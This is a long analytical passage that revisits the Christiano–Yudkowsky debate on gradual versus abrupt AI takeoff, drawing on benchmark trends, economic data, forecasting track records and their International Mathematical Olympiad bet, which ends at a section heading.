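The larger change has been in the growth rate. Among models without reasoning training, the record rose by about 6 points a year. When the first reasoning models came out, their trend line started almost five points above the older one, equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. The new line then rose more than twice as fast. Extending the older line gives a score of about 146 in November 2026, which puts Fable 5.2 more than four years ahead of that trend.

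Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for this change by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early data and checking how well each predicted later results. It found strong evidence of acceleration in the index, in METR's time horizon and in a set of mathematics tests. A fourth measure, WeirdML, showed none, perhaps because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Reasoning training has concentrated on mathematics and programming, so progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

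Two straight lines, one for each kind of model, fitted the three accelerating measures best. But several curves that keep getting steeper fitted almost as well, so the data cannot show whether progress sped up once or is still speeding up. The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model was released, and estimated that the pace rose from about 8 to 15 points a year.

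Progress may have accelerated again in 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, which raised the record by more than 11 points in five months, a pace of almost 28 points a year. This comparison uses two editions of the index and covers a period with few records, so one unusually good model could account for much of the apparent acceleration.

On these figures, the biggest jumps in general AI have equalled months of past progress, while AlphaGo's equalled six to twelve years. This fits Christiano's expectation that jumps would shrink as a field became more crowded. But part of the difference comes from measuring jumps in years of past progress, which makes the same jump look smaller when AI is improving faster. A five-point jump equals ten months of progress when the trend rises by 6 points a year, but only four months when it rises by 14.

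### Unequal units

All these calculations assume that a point, or a doubling, means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. For tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, the time a person needs has little to do with how hard the task is for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

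The best models crossed most of that easy range between 2023 and late 2024. METR's measure probably overstated progress in those years, and the models then advanced even faster through the harder range. If Fithian is right, the acceleration is greater than METR's graph suggests.

Progress in chess can also look linear or exponential, depending on the measure. According to a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the ratings of chess programs had risen in a straight line for decades while computers improved exponentially. Some readers replied that steady gains in Elo should count as exponential gains in quality. They had a point, since gaining 50 points a year multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by about 1.33 each year.

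No fact about chess or AI determines which scale is right, so a straight line on the Epoch index does not prove that AI's abilities grow at a constant rate. The choice of scale matters less for small jumps than for large ones. A model four or five months ahead of the trend will be a few months ahead on any reasonable scale, because the trend needs extending only slightly to reach it. Measuring a ten-year jump would require extending the trend much further, and a straight line and a curve could give very different estimates of its size.

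### Benchmarks and ordinary work

Benchmark scores can also improve much faster than models' performance on the work people want done. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean real work lagged benchmarks by about 18 months. But Naam found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than such forecasts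 implied, so the lag may be getting longer.

METR has always said that its tasks are unusually tidy. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times know as little about the project as a new employee would. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily replace an experienced worker for a day.

Progress also looks uneven when compared with forecasts. In January 2026, the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) predicted what AI would be able to do by the end of the year in five areas, and it checked the results in August. Mathematics was well ahead of the forecasts, and playing and designing games were a little ahead. Video and practical organization were roughly on schedule, and AI was still nowhere near planning a wedding for 100 guests on its own. Overall, milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected. This counts somewhat against gradualists'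 hope that people can see what is coming, but a leap that surprised everyone would have produced much larger errors.

### Economic effects so far

AI's effect on total output has been small. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centres had raised US output by only about 0.3%, partly because companies import so much of the equipment. Including the accompanying stock market boom, he put the increase at about 0.6%, or roughly three months of normal American growth. These gains come from spending on AI rather than from the work it does. Furman called the evidence for productivity gains "debatable and not large".

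Adoption has been much faster. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that 1.2 billion people used its products every week in September 2026. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023.

Revenue has also grown quickly, though from a low base. *The Next Web* reported in November that OpenAI had taken in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier, with an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. *Fortune* reported that by the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months before.

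Christiano had suggested that revenue from general AI systems should reach tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth became explosive. Getting from $50 billion to $10 trillion takes a 200-fold increase, or almost five years if revenue triples every year. Counting OpenAI's rivals would shorten that by only one year if the whole industry earned three times as much as OpenAI.

A world with very capable AI and nearly normal economic growth fits part of Yudkowsky's view and part of Christiano's. Economic output has grown much as Yudkowsky predicted. He thought AI might not raise it much before AGI arrived, either because its owners had not yet put it to use or because it was not useful enough. More than a billion people now use AI, which leaves the second explanation. AI development so far has been closer to what Christiano expected. Many companies have invested heavily, the leaders are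 weeks or months apart, and new records are months ahead of the trend.

It is unclear why AI does so well on tests but has had so little effect on economic output. The tests may overstate AI's ability, and it may still lack the judgement and reliability that most jobs require. Current models would then fall short of the "slightly worse" AI in Christiano's argument, and growth should pick up as those weaknesses disappear. Alternatively, AI may already be good enough for much of the economy, but companies may be slow to reorganize. In that case, output could stay near its trend while AI became overwhelmingly powerful, as Yudkowsky expected, even without a jump in AI's abilities.

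Results on real work favour the first explanation for now. But models might overcome their remaining weaknesses so quickly that much stronger AI arrives before output responds.

### Models the public cannot see

The public trend lines date models by when companies release them, not when they build them. OpenAI said in July 2025 that it would not release a model as good as its Mathematical Olympiad system for many months. A reader of Redwood Research's blog inferred that the forthcoming GPT-5 might be significantly behind OpenAI's internal models. In November 2026, *Axios* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones.

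If companies always release models six months after finishing them, the public trend line on Epoch AI's index is seven points too low but has the correct slope. The slope is distorted when the delay changes. If the delay grows from three months to nine over a year, companies make a full year of progress internally, or 14 points, but the public sees only six months of it, or 7 points. If they then release everything at once, the public record jumps by more than 10 points, although nothing sudden has happened inside the companies.

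Conclusions about progress in 2026 may already depend on whether internal models are counted. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single step up when the company released Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. That reading is hard to defend when Anthropic's internal models are included.

Secrecy can also make progress abrupt for the public even when it is smooth for a company's researchers, because the public learns about a model only when the company releases it or loses control of it. Christiano expected progress that was smooth for one group to be smooth for the other. If companies keep their best models for internal use, the first AGI could be the unreleased prototype that Yudkowsky expected, even if progress inside the company is steady.

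## The charge that the abrupt view avoided testable predictions

Christiano complained in 2021 that Yudkowsky's view was compatible with too many outcomes. Normal economic growth, steady benchmark scores and an unreleased prototype that suddenly turns out to matter would all fit it.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed *Takeoff speeds* on 14 September, Yudkowsky wrote that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 had surprised people who accepted Hanson's arguments. Christiano replied that nobody can make this criticism of a rival view without having made some prediction of their own. He said Yudkowsky's model predicted crazy things at the end and nothing crazy beforehand, "so I don't know what's prohibited". Christiano could accept a disagreement with no testable consequences, but he said that Yudkowsky shouldn't then claim that his worldview had made great predictions.

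A week later, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky were unable to resolve the same point. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky would "really just waffle" when asked for almost any prediction about the time before the end. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't think he knew much about that period. Christiano said that if their methods led to the same predictions on every question until the end, neither method could have the better track record.

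Christiano's charge could mean that the abrupt view rules out nothing anyone could observe in time, that its forecasts are too vague to score, or that Yudkowsky declined to commit himself. If the view rules out nothing, events can't support it. But if Yudkowsky simply won't bet on it, someone else may still be able to test it.

### What Yudkowsky committed himself to

The abrupt view did rule out some outcomes. Yudkowsky was confident that world output would not double over a four-year period before the end, and he named other events that would favour Christiano's view. He said that if Tesla were getting ready to build a factory that could copy itself, including its mining inputs, chips and solar panels, the world would clearly be the one Christiano described. If spending on particular AGI projects passed $50 billion, he said, an observer should start to lean slightly towards Christiano.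 He thought spending close to $10 trillion might be about 20 times as likely under Christiano's view as under his own.

The $50 billion marker may already have been reached. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Spending even a fifth of that would count slightly in Christiano's favour by Yudkowsky's standard.

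As Yudkowsky himself pointed out, all these markers could support Christiano's view before the end but could only count against his own. When he asked what evidence for his view might appear in time, Christiano suggested that machine learning might run into obstacles short of human level, or that AI might suddenly improve in some field people cared about. Neither follows firmly from Yudkowsky's theory.

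Some of Yudkowsky's forecasts were very broad. He said he would have no right to feel very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers adopted it everywhere. He thought he might be talked into letting Christiano describe how Codex would develop and then betting on "literally anything else but that". A broad forecast can still beat a narrow one, even if it sounds like a refusal to predict. Revenue from coding assistants later grew much faster than Christiano had guessed, so Yudkowsky would probably have won.

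Yudkowsky also predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a narrow task to doing it better than any human. This forecast is testable, but Christiano also expected such transitions to take years instead of the decades they had taken in chess and Go. Yudkowsky predicted that someone would collect the data and find the trend, and that he and Christiano would both say they had expected it.

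Yudkowsky and Christiano did differ about language models. Both thought GPT-3 didn't really understand what was going on, and both expected later models to overcome this weakness before the end. Yudkowsky thought that would take a big architectural innovation, while Christiano thought more layers, and perhaps a different training objective, would be enough. Yudkowsky admitted that this was hard to bet on, because developers would make many changes anyway and some might count as big. The gains from reasoning training, which changed the objective more than the architecture, somewhat favour Christiano's view.

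The complaint that Yudkowsky declined to commit to predictions is partly fair. Christiano let him choose any topic, and he rarely had a number to offer. He had decided that learning to beat superforecasters (people with proven forecasting records) in particular fields was not worth his effort, and Christiano accepted this. When Christiano and colleagues continued the discussion the next day, Yudkowsky gave another reason. He and Christiano each believed the present world fit his own view, so each was disappointed when he asked the other for a surprising prediction about it.

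But Yudkowsky volunteered some evidence against his own view. He told Ngo that GPT-3's abilities were some evidence for Dario Amodei's view, which seemed close to Christiano's. In October 2021 he posted a link that struck him as "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view.

### Theories about the end only

Yudkowsky's main defence was that he had never claimed to know what the approach to AGI would look like. He compared this period to a rocket's turbulent flight through the atmosphere, and said his more confident statements were about what happens after the turbulence subsides.

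A theory can, in principle, predict an eventual outcome without predicting what happens before it. An engineer may be sure that a bridge will collapse under a thousand tons without knowing how much it will sag under ten. But the engineer's confidence comes from tests on steel and from other bridges, because watching cars cross safely provides little evidence about the collapse. Yudkowsky likewise needs evidence beyond AI's progress so far, such as human evolution.

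In a separate discussion with Ngo that autumn, he said his original argument, that a sufficiently smart AGI outside human control will improve itself explosively, was "unfalsified". He said he had never meant that AI would reach human-level generality this way. Deep learning had produced powerful abilities by a more boring route, applying huge amounts of computing power, so he thought he had made a correct argument about the wrong subject.

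Ngo objected that the argument also relied on an unstated premise, that nothing else would make self-improvement much less relevant. If that premise was false, the argument was wrong, not just about a different subject. Yudkowsky agreed and said he had learned to state such premises explicitly. The objection matters because a theory about the endpoint can pass every test and still describe something that happens too late to be important.

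The defence is also hard to reconcile with how Yudkowsky used AlphaGo. He recalled that superforecasters had given it about a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol, and that he hadn't disagreed. When he asked whether Christiano was on record as expecting the win, Christiano had to search his old comments. Yudkowsky could still argue that surprises like AlphaGo show that the world is less orderly than Christiano thinks, but judging that claim would require knowing how likely each of them had thought such surprises were.

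### EfficientZero

On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky thought he had found a result on which his and Christiano's views clearly differed. EfficientZero, a program from Tsinghua University and Berkeley, had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames. That is about two hours of play, because the program uses only every fourth frame. DeepMind's MuZero had trained on 200 million frames. According to the transcript of their discussion, Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI". He considered this line of research the closest thing to a path to AGI and believed DeepMind had put substantial effort into it.

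MuZero and EfficientZero both learn to predict where their moves will lead. MuZero's training checks its predictions of rewards, of how good a position is and of which moves to make, which gives it only a little information at each step. EfficientZero's training also compares the situation it predicted with the frame that comes next. That comparison involves at least a few hundred numbers, so the program learns much more from each step. Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, found the idea so obvious that she wondered why DeepMind hadn't already tried it.

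MuZero had apparently reached a higher level of play than EfficientZero, so the 2,000-fold difference in their frame counts, 200 million against 100,000, does not directly measure the improvement. With its 100,000 frames, EfficientZero scored about 2.8 times as much as the previous best program. Yudkowsky pointed out that a ratio of scores is not very informative, and that it is more useful to ask how many frames the older method would need to catch up. Gwern, an independent researcher, estimated that a version of MuZero that uses frames more efficiently would need about four times as many as EfficientZero.

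Christiano guessed that programs had become about four times as efficient on this test in one year and twice as efficient in the next, so he did not find another fourfold gain "mindblowing". A small academic group held the record on the test, with a program that predicted better than MuZero but planned less well. MuZero had never held the record. Christiano thought anybody willing to combine the two methods could expect to beat both. Few people had tried, because learning Atari games in two hours has almost no economic value.

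He also said the gain would have surprised him more if DeepMind had made a comparable effort in 2020 and failed, in which case he might have given a similar new project only a 10–20% chance of such a gain. Barnes then heard from a friend at DeepMind that people there had tried the idea before they were focusing on learning from little data, found no benefit, and ignored it for a while. DeepMind also published a similar method within days.

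On 5 November, Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of Open Philanthropy, asked why Yudkowsky had not withdrawn the claim once the estimate of EfficientZero's gain fell to a factor of four. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years would not challenge Christiano's view at all, though a tenfold gain could have produced the kind of jumpy progress he had in mind. Three weeks later he told Christiano "you win a Bayes point", and blamed part of his mistake on rushing back with exciting news. One of EfficientZero's creators told Yudkowsky that they hadn't measured the gain systematically, and Christiano agreed that the episode was only a small piece of evidence.

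This time Yudkowsky made a definite prediction, and he acknowledged that it was probably wrong. But the prediction tested his understanding of Christiano's view more than his own theory, which allowed such a jump but did not require one.

### When a correct forecast earns nothing

Christiano said afterwards that he should get some credit every time something looked boring to him. He would deserve that credit only if Yudkowsky had thought the boring outcome less likely than Christiano did.

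Suppose two forecasters start with equal weight. After each event, an observer multiplies the ratio of their weights by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. Each doubling of the weight ratio is one bit of epistemic credit. Christiano once worked through a case with eight possible surprises, in which he gave each a 4% chance and Yudkowsky gave each 12%. If none happens, Christiano's weight relative to Yudkowsky's rises by a factor of (0.96/0.88)<sup>8</sup>, or about 2. If exactly one happens, Yudkowsky's weight relative to Christiano's rises by a factor of 3 × (0.88/0.96)<sup>7</sup>, or about 1.6.

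| Probability of each surprise | None of the eight happens | Exactly one happens |
|---|---|---|
| Both say 12% | No change | No change |
| Christiano 4%, Yudkowsky 6% | 1.2 to 1 for Christiano | 1.3 to 1 for Yudkowsky |
| Christiano 4%, Yudkowsky 12% | 2 to 1 for Christiano | 1.6 to 1 for Yudkowsky |

If two views assign the same probabilities to the possible outcomes, their relative weights don't change even when every forecast comes true. This roughly applies to world output, since both men expected ordinary growth until fairly late. It would also apply to AlphaGo if both had accepted the superforecasters' 20% estimate.

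The last row matches how Yudkowsky thought the evidence would accumulate. He said that even jerky progress must look slow almost all the time, so Christiano would win a little credit in most weeks and Yudkowsky would win back more once every year or two. This is reasonable, but somebody has to define a surprise beforehand and record how likely each side thinks one is. Otherwise both can believe they are ahead, because Yudkowsky can count the jumps and Christiano can count the quiet weeks.

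In the comments on their first exchange, Yudkowsky described his own view as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. Both would therefore extend current trends when forecasting the next few years. Christiano suspected that they disagreed about more than this, but said that if they did agree, Yudkowsky shouldn't point to the world five years later as proof that he had been right.

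### What could count against gradualism

Yudkowsky had a similar complaint about Christiano. Whenever he looked for an event that would test the gradual view, he felt he was told that the current world was too unlike the conditions the view described. He also thought that someone could always find a precursor or fit a suitable curve afterwards. For example, after a sudden, catastrophic jump, any survivors might fit a hyperbola to the last three years and claim that the jump had followed the trend.

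GPT-3 had already caused a similar argument. Matthew Barnett wrote in the comments that GPT-3 was only about one or two years ahead of the trend on a standard test of predicting text. Gwern answered that the smooth trend was irrelevant, and asked who had predicted in 2018 that models would start to learn new tasks from a few examples once they were about ten times the size of GPT-2. Barnett replied that people rarely make such specific forecasts, and that predicting a model's measured performance is a different question.

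Gwern's objection is strong against anyone who uses smooth test scores to show that AI's abilities are foreseeable. It is weaker against Christiano, who offered to forecast revenue, jobs and benchmark results, and named types of event that would count against his view. A big AI application that came from a clever insight in a neglected field would seriously challenge that view, and a larger application would challenge it more. For example, he would have been very surprised if the EfficientZero paper had been crucial to making robots work.

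He also said that AI which looked really smart but added little value would make him think Yudkowsky's view was right, though he thought this would be hard to define. Something like this has happened, since models do extremely well on tests but have barely affected world output. But he also said slow growth of the AI industry would support Yudkowsky's view, and AI companies' revenue has grown very quickly.

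One of Christiano's forecasts looks worse. He didn't expect automated researchers that could do the machine learning experiments of 2020 without human input to appear before a four-year doubling of world output, though he allowed that they might appear at its start. By late 2026, AI agents could complete many tasks that take skilled people days, so they can probably do a good number of those experiments. If such automated researchers now exist, the forecast can be right only if world output doubles by about 2030.

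Christiano also wrongly predicted that the chip designer Nvidia would lose its large markup as competitors caught up, and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, instead rose from about 65% to 75% over the next three financial years, and in October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. The mistake is relevant to takeoff because Christiano also expected competition to keep any one AI project from getting far ahead. But Yudkowsky had offered no forecast of his own, and Christiano had warned him that without one he couldn't later claim that reality had proved him right.

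Gradualism could be proved wrong, and parts of Christiano's version have been seriously challenged. But his central claim is hard to refute in time to matter, because it fails decisively only if world output doubles within a year without an earlier four-year doubling, or if the world ends before either doubling.

### The arguments over track records in 2022

The dispute became more personal in May 2022, when a LessWrong user called Jotto999 posted *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*. Yudkowsky had complained that forecasters on Metaculus were slowly moving in directions he had foreseen years earlier. Jotto999 objected that Yudkowsky had no public record of scored forecasts to support this, and compared him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession, says nobody can know when it will come, and claims credit whenever the market falls.

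Yudkowsky's remark contains a fair point about method. If a forecast keeps moving in the same direction, its makers should probably have moved it further at the start. But that direction is easy to see afterwards. To show that he had seen it in advance, Yudkowsky needed to publish his own numbers while the forecast was still wrong.

Yudkowsky did have a few commitments on record, including a bet with Christiano about the Mathematical Olympiad and a 2017 bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, which Yudkowsky loses if the world still exists on 1 January 2030. Neither bet had been settled by May 2022. The bet with Caplan is also a poor guide to Yudkowsky's probabilities, since Bensinger later corrected Cotra for attributing to him a more than two-thirds chance of doom by 2030.

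In June, Ben Garfinkel argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* that people should be wary of adopting Yudkowsky's very high estimates of the risk. He pointed out that until at least 1999 Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 Yudkowsky had thought his own small group could build an AI more capable than humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also counted Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate against him, because Yudkowsky had given so much weight to the idea of a small project making a sudden leap without much computing power.

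Defenders replied that it was unfair to judge Yudkowsky by what he believed at about 20, especially since he had publicly described his early mistakes. They also objected that the record consisted mainly of failures and left out how early he had taken AI risk seriously. Both replies have some merit. Garfinkel had acknowledged Yudkowsky's age, and his examples supported a case against deference but did not measure Yudkowsky's overall accuracy. The surveys of 2020 and 2021 also suggest that most researchers were not simply adopting Yudkowsky's estimates.

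Garfinkel's criticism differs from Christiano's because it concerns forecasts that were clear enough to test. Yudkowsky's forecasts about nanotechnology and early AI turned out to be wrong, which is evidence that he was once overconfident about sudden technological change, including in AI. However, he made them about twenty years before his exchange with Christiano.

People read the outcome of the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky differently. Yudkowsky thought that events between 2015 and 2020 were even further from Hanson's expectations than his own position had been, and he counted this as his own mistake. Hanson did expect general AI to be much further off and to need many separate pieces of knowledge. But the systems that proved him wrong came from well-funded laboratories with enormous computing power, not from a small team with one or two new insights.

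## The search for bets and the Mathematical Olympiad wager

Christiano complained that Yudkowsky would not commit to predictions, so the two spent part of the autumn of 2021 looking for something to bet on. They considered translation software, self-driving cars and the size of future breakthroughs, but their only clear bet was about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for teenagers. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out the terms in February 2022.

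### Why most of the bets failed

Yudkowsky and Christiano often expected the same thing. On 4 November 2021, Yudkowsky asked whether in 2024 he could hire an artist who spoke no English and talk to them almost seamlessly through a machine translator. Christiano's median forecast was yes, with translations about as good as an above-average bilingual speaker could type. Yudkowsky also thought this was within reach, and both expected it to earn little money. Christiano and colleagues came closer to disagreeing with Yudkowsky about who would build the translator. Christiano leaned towards Google, using ordinary methods, and thought Yudkowsky's expectations were spread across more possibilities, but neither gave a probability.

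In May 2024, OpenAI demonstrated its general-purpose model GPT-4o translating live between spoken English and Italian. The demonstration fits the broader forecast slightly better, but nobody can say how much better because there are no numbers on record.

Christiano did give numbers for self-driving cars. He put the chance that Tesla would have full self-driving in 2024 at one in three. If it didn't, he gave a 10% chance that its rival Waymo would be operating in about half of the large American cities. At the end of 2024, Tesla's cars still needed a driver to supervise them, and Waymo carried the public in only a few cities. Christiano had correctly judged both developments unlikely, but Yudkowsky had only asked the questions, so there was no second forecast to compare.

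The size of future breakthroughs looked like a more promising subject for a bet. In September, Christiano had said that within a few years he would be very surprised if a clever innovation helped more than quadrupling the computing power. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer would have counted. Christiano checked the original paper and read it as showing roughly a hundredfold gain on English-to-German translation and a tenfold gain on English-to-French. He admitted that this surprised him and was evidence against his view, but he expected such gains to shrink as fields grew. If DeepMind matched Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, at translation the next year with a tenth of the computing power, he would call it "a significant strike against Paul".

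To settle such a bet, someone would have to train the old and new designs to the same quality and compare the costs. Christiano and colleagues doubted that anyone would do this. Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that anyone would publish the figures for expensive models. He imagined DeepMind announcing a twelvefold gain, and a critic replying that the comparison was with a year-old rival system and that the new system also included somebody else's improvement. Christiano expected arguments about whether a new application was valuable enough to matter.

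Cotra suggested betting on how many of a basket of performance measures would rise above their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky liked the principle but expected both of them to look up the same data and extrapolate the same lines. He thought betting would be easier if they couldn't see the graphs and knew only, say, the values for 2010 and 2011. Such a bet would have tested their general outlooks, but it would have required questions whose history neither already knew.

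### Betting on the end of the world

Yudkowsky found it easier to name events that would favour Christiano. Commenting on the February 2022 post, he listed three: fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, world output doubling over some four-year period before the end, and somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano was happy to bet on growth, but he didn't expect many such programmers ever to exist, and he thought the $10 trillion model would come only after people had faced the danger from misaligned AI.

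He offered a 25% chance that, before 2045, the economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years, in a way that both men felt was due to automation. Four years of 10% growth raise output by about 46%, so this condition was easier to meet than a doubling.

Christiano could collect as soon as the fourth year of fast growth ended. Yudkowsky would normally have to wait until around 2045, because the growth might still come before then. He could collect earlier only if the world was about to end, with too little time left for four such years. Christiano suggested paying Yudkowsky early if, for example, output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He admitted that the conditions were rather arbitrary and that a payment right before the end was unsatisfying. Without the 2045 deadline, Christiano could have offered a higher probability, but Yudkowsky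 would have found it even harder to win.

Someone who bets that the world will end can be paid in advance, while the money is still useful. In the 2017 bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky, Caplan paid $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. But Christiano and Yudkowsky wanted a result that would help other researchers decide whose judgement to trust, and paying in advance doesn't make that result arrive any sooner.

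### The terms of the Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students. Contestants write proofs for six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day for three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, and roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold. A gold medal usually requires five complete solutions, though according to Epoch AI (2025), four were enough in three of the ten years before 2025. AI researchers had already set a goal of building a system that could win gold, which they called the IMO Grand Challenge.

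Christiano, who had competed in the 2008 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), first said in November 2021 that an AI gold medal was significantly more than five years away. He gave it less than a 4% chance by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, without the IMO Grand Challenge's requirement that the AI be publicly available before the contest. Christiano then looked at past problems and medal thresholds and doubled his estimate.

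| What an AI achieves at an Olympiad in 2022–2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | At least 16% |
| The hardest problem | 4% | No forecast |
| Bronze or silver, but no gold | About 20%, with little thought | No forecast |

Christiano felt surest about the hardest problems, especially those that need an original idea. He thought an AI was more likely to win gold than to solve these, because it could get lucky. It had four contests to try, the first problem of each day is often easy, and programs can solve many geometry problems by calculation alone. A commenter who had been on the jury of a similar contest said that in 2015 a specialized program might have scored 35 of the 42 points without coming close to solving the sixth problem.

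To avoid arguing later about which problem was hardest, Christiano set a rule. Problem 6 would count as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In either case, problem 3 would count instead. Combinatorics deals with counting and arranging things, and often calls for a new idea. Christiano would have preferred to choose after seeing the problems, but thought it better to commit to a procedure. Yudkowsky never bet on this part.

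### One bit against an eighth

The stake was epistemic credit, measured by comparing the probabilities the two men had given to whatever happened.

| Outcome | Ratio of probabilities | Credit | Weights, if equal before |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wins gold | 16% / 8% = 2 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky 67%, Christiano 33% |
| No AI wins gold | 92% / 84% = 1.10 | 0.13 bit to Christiano | Yudkowsky 48%, Christiano 52% |

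Christiano rounded the 0.13 to an eighth of a bit. He would have needed nearly eight results like the second to make up for one like the first, which is fair because he thought the first was very unlikely. He could expect to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bit, by his own estimate of 8%. Yudkowsky could expect to gain about 0.05 bit by his estimate of 16%. Either of them would have needed at least 20 such bets to expect a lead of one full bit, so Christiano was right to wish for more bets.

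Christiano had originally written that if Yudkowsky won the bet, Yudkowsky should get twice as much weight as Christiano. A commenter thought this was far too strong and would have moved from equal weights to a ratio of only about 1.05 to 1. Christiano mostly agreed and moved the sentence to a footnote, because the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, and neither had studied the question carefully.

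He also encouraged Yudkowsky to state a higher probability if he had one, since "at least 16%" could mean 17% or 60%. Yudkowsky didn't, so Christiano treated the figure as exactly 16%. One reader put the chance at 30% and, when asked why, cited only an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. By the same arithmetic, that reader outscored Yudkowsky by 0.9 bits and Christiano by 1.9, which shows that a forecaster can score well on a single question without a good theory.

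### What Christiano promised to conclude

Christiano said that if an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of an abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%, and of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He would take the win as significant evidence that social facts and engineering effort would limit takeoff more than the slow, smooth improvement from larger models would. It would also support Yudkowsky's claim that the future is hard to predict, because Christiano thought his own picture was clear enough to justify his surprise at a win.

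The first of these updates, from 30% to 50%, implies that he thought gold was about 2.3 times as likely if takeoff would be abrupt as if it would be gradual. With an overall chance of 8%, that means roughly 13% in the abrupt case and 6% in the gradual one. If no AI had won gold, he should have lowered his 30% to about 28%.

Christiano also listed the bet's limits. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, so the result would be little evidence about how intelligence works. There was hardly any past trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in theorem proving, so a win for Yudkowsky couldn't refute Christiano's claim that progress is continuous in crowded fields. Because theorem proving had little economic value, such a win couldn't refute his claim that people invest heavily in important technologies before they become overwhelming. He called the bet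 mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

Another commenter would have taken Yudkowsky's side for different reasons, and believed that most people in deep learning would give a probability even higher than 16%. This made Christiano uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual position. Public forecasters had been much more doubtful, with a median date for an AI gold of 2043 in July 2021, though this had moved to 2029 a year later. Yudkowsky was therefore well ahead of the public forecast, but if the commenter was right, a win would not favor his theory over the ordinary optimism of people who build neural networks.

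### Silver in 2024 and gold in 2025

In July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of that year's six problems. They scored 28 points, one short of gold. Some of the solutions took days, so the result would not have counted under the bet even with the extra point. Christiano had said that a silver would not change his mind or earn Yudkowsky any credit.

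Before the 2025 contest, Christiano clarified the terms on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a form that a computer could check. It had to finish each day's problems in four and a half hours and submit one final answer to each, with no credit for incomplete solutions. Its developers had to fix the system before seeing the problems. They could divide their computing power among a hundred approaches if an automatic rule chose between the answers, but they could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best one.

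He also tried to settle an ambiguity about when the AI had to exist. Yudkowsky had said "by end of 2025", whereas Christiano had meant an AI built before the contest. If an AI built after the contest had been allowed to attempt the 2025 problems, he would have given 10% instead of 8%.

In the same comment, Christiano wrote that public progress in mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. An event with an 8% chance sits at about the 92nd percentile, so he was close to losing before the contest began. He also thought he had made the common mistake of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are for a machine. Yudkowsky had naturally chosen the subject on which they differed most. Christiano had corrected much of this error in 2021, during the week he raised his estimate, but suspected that a wish to stay consistent had kept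 the final figure too low. Traders on the site still gave gold only about a 45% chance.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind then announced that experimental language models had each solved five of the six problems, as Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* describes. Each model scored 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. The Olympiad's own graders marked Google's answers, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. Christiano confirmed the result, which won Yudkowsky his bit. Manifold resolved the market on 9 December 2025 and paid out to those who had bet on gold.

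### The hardest problem

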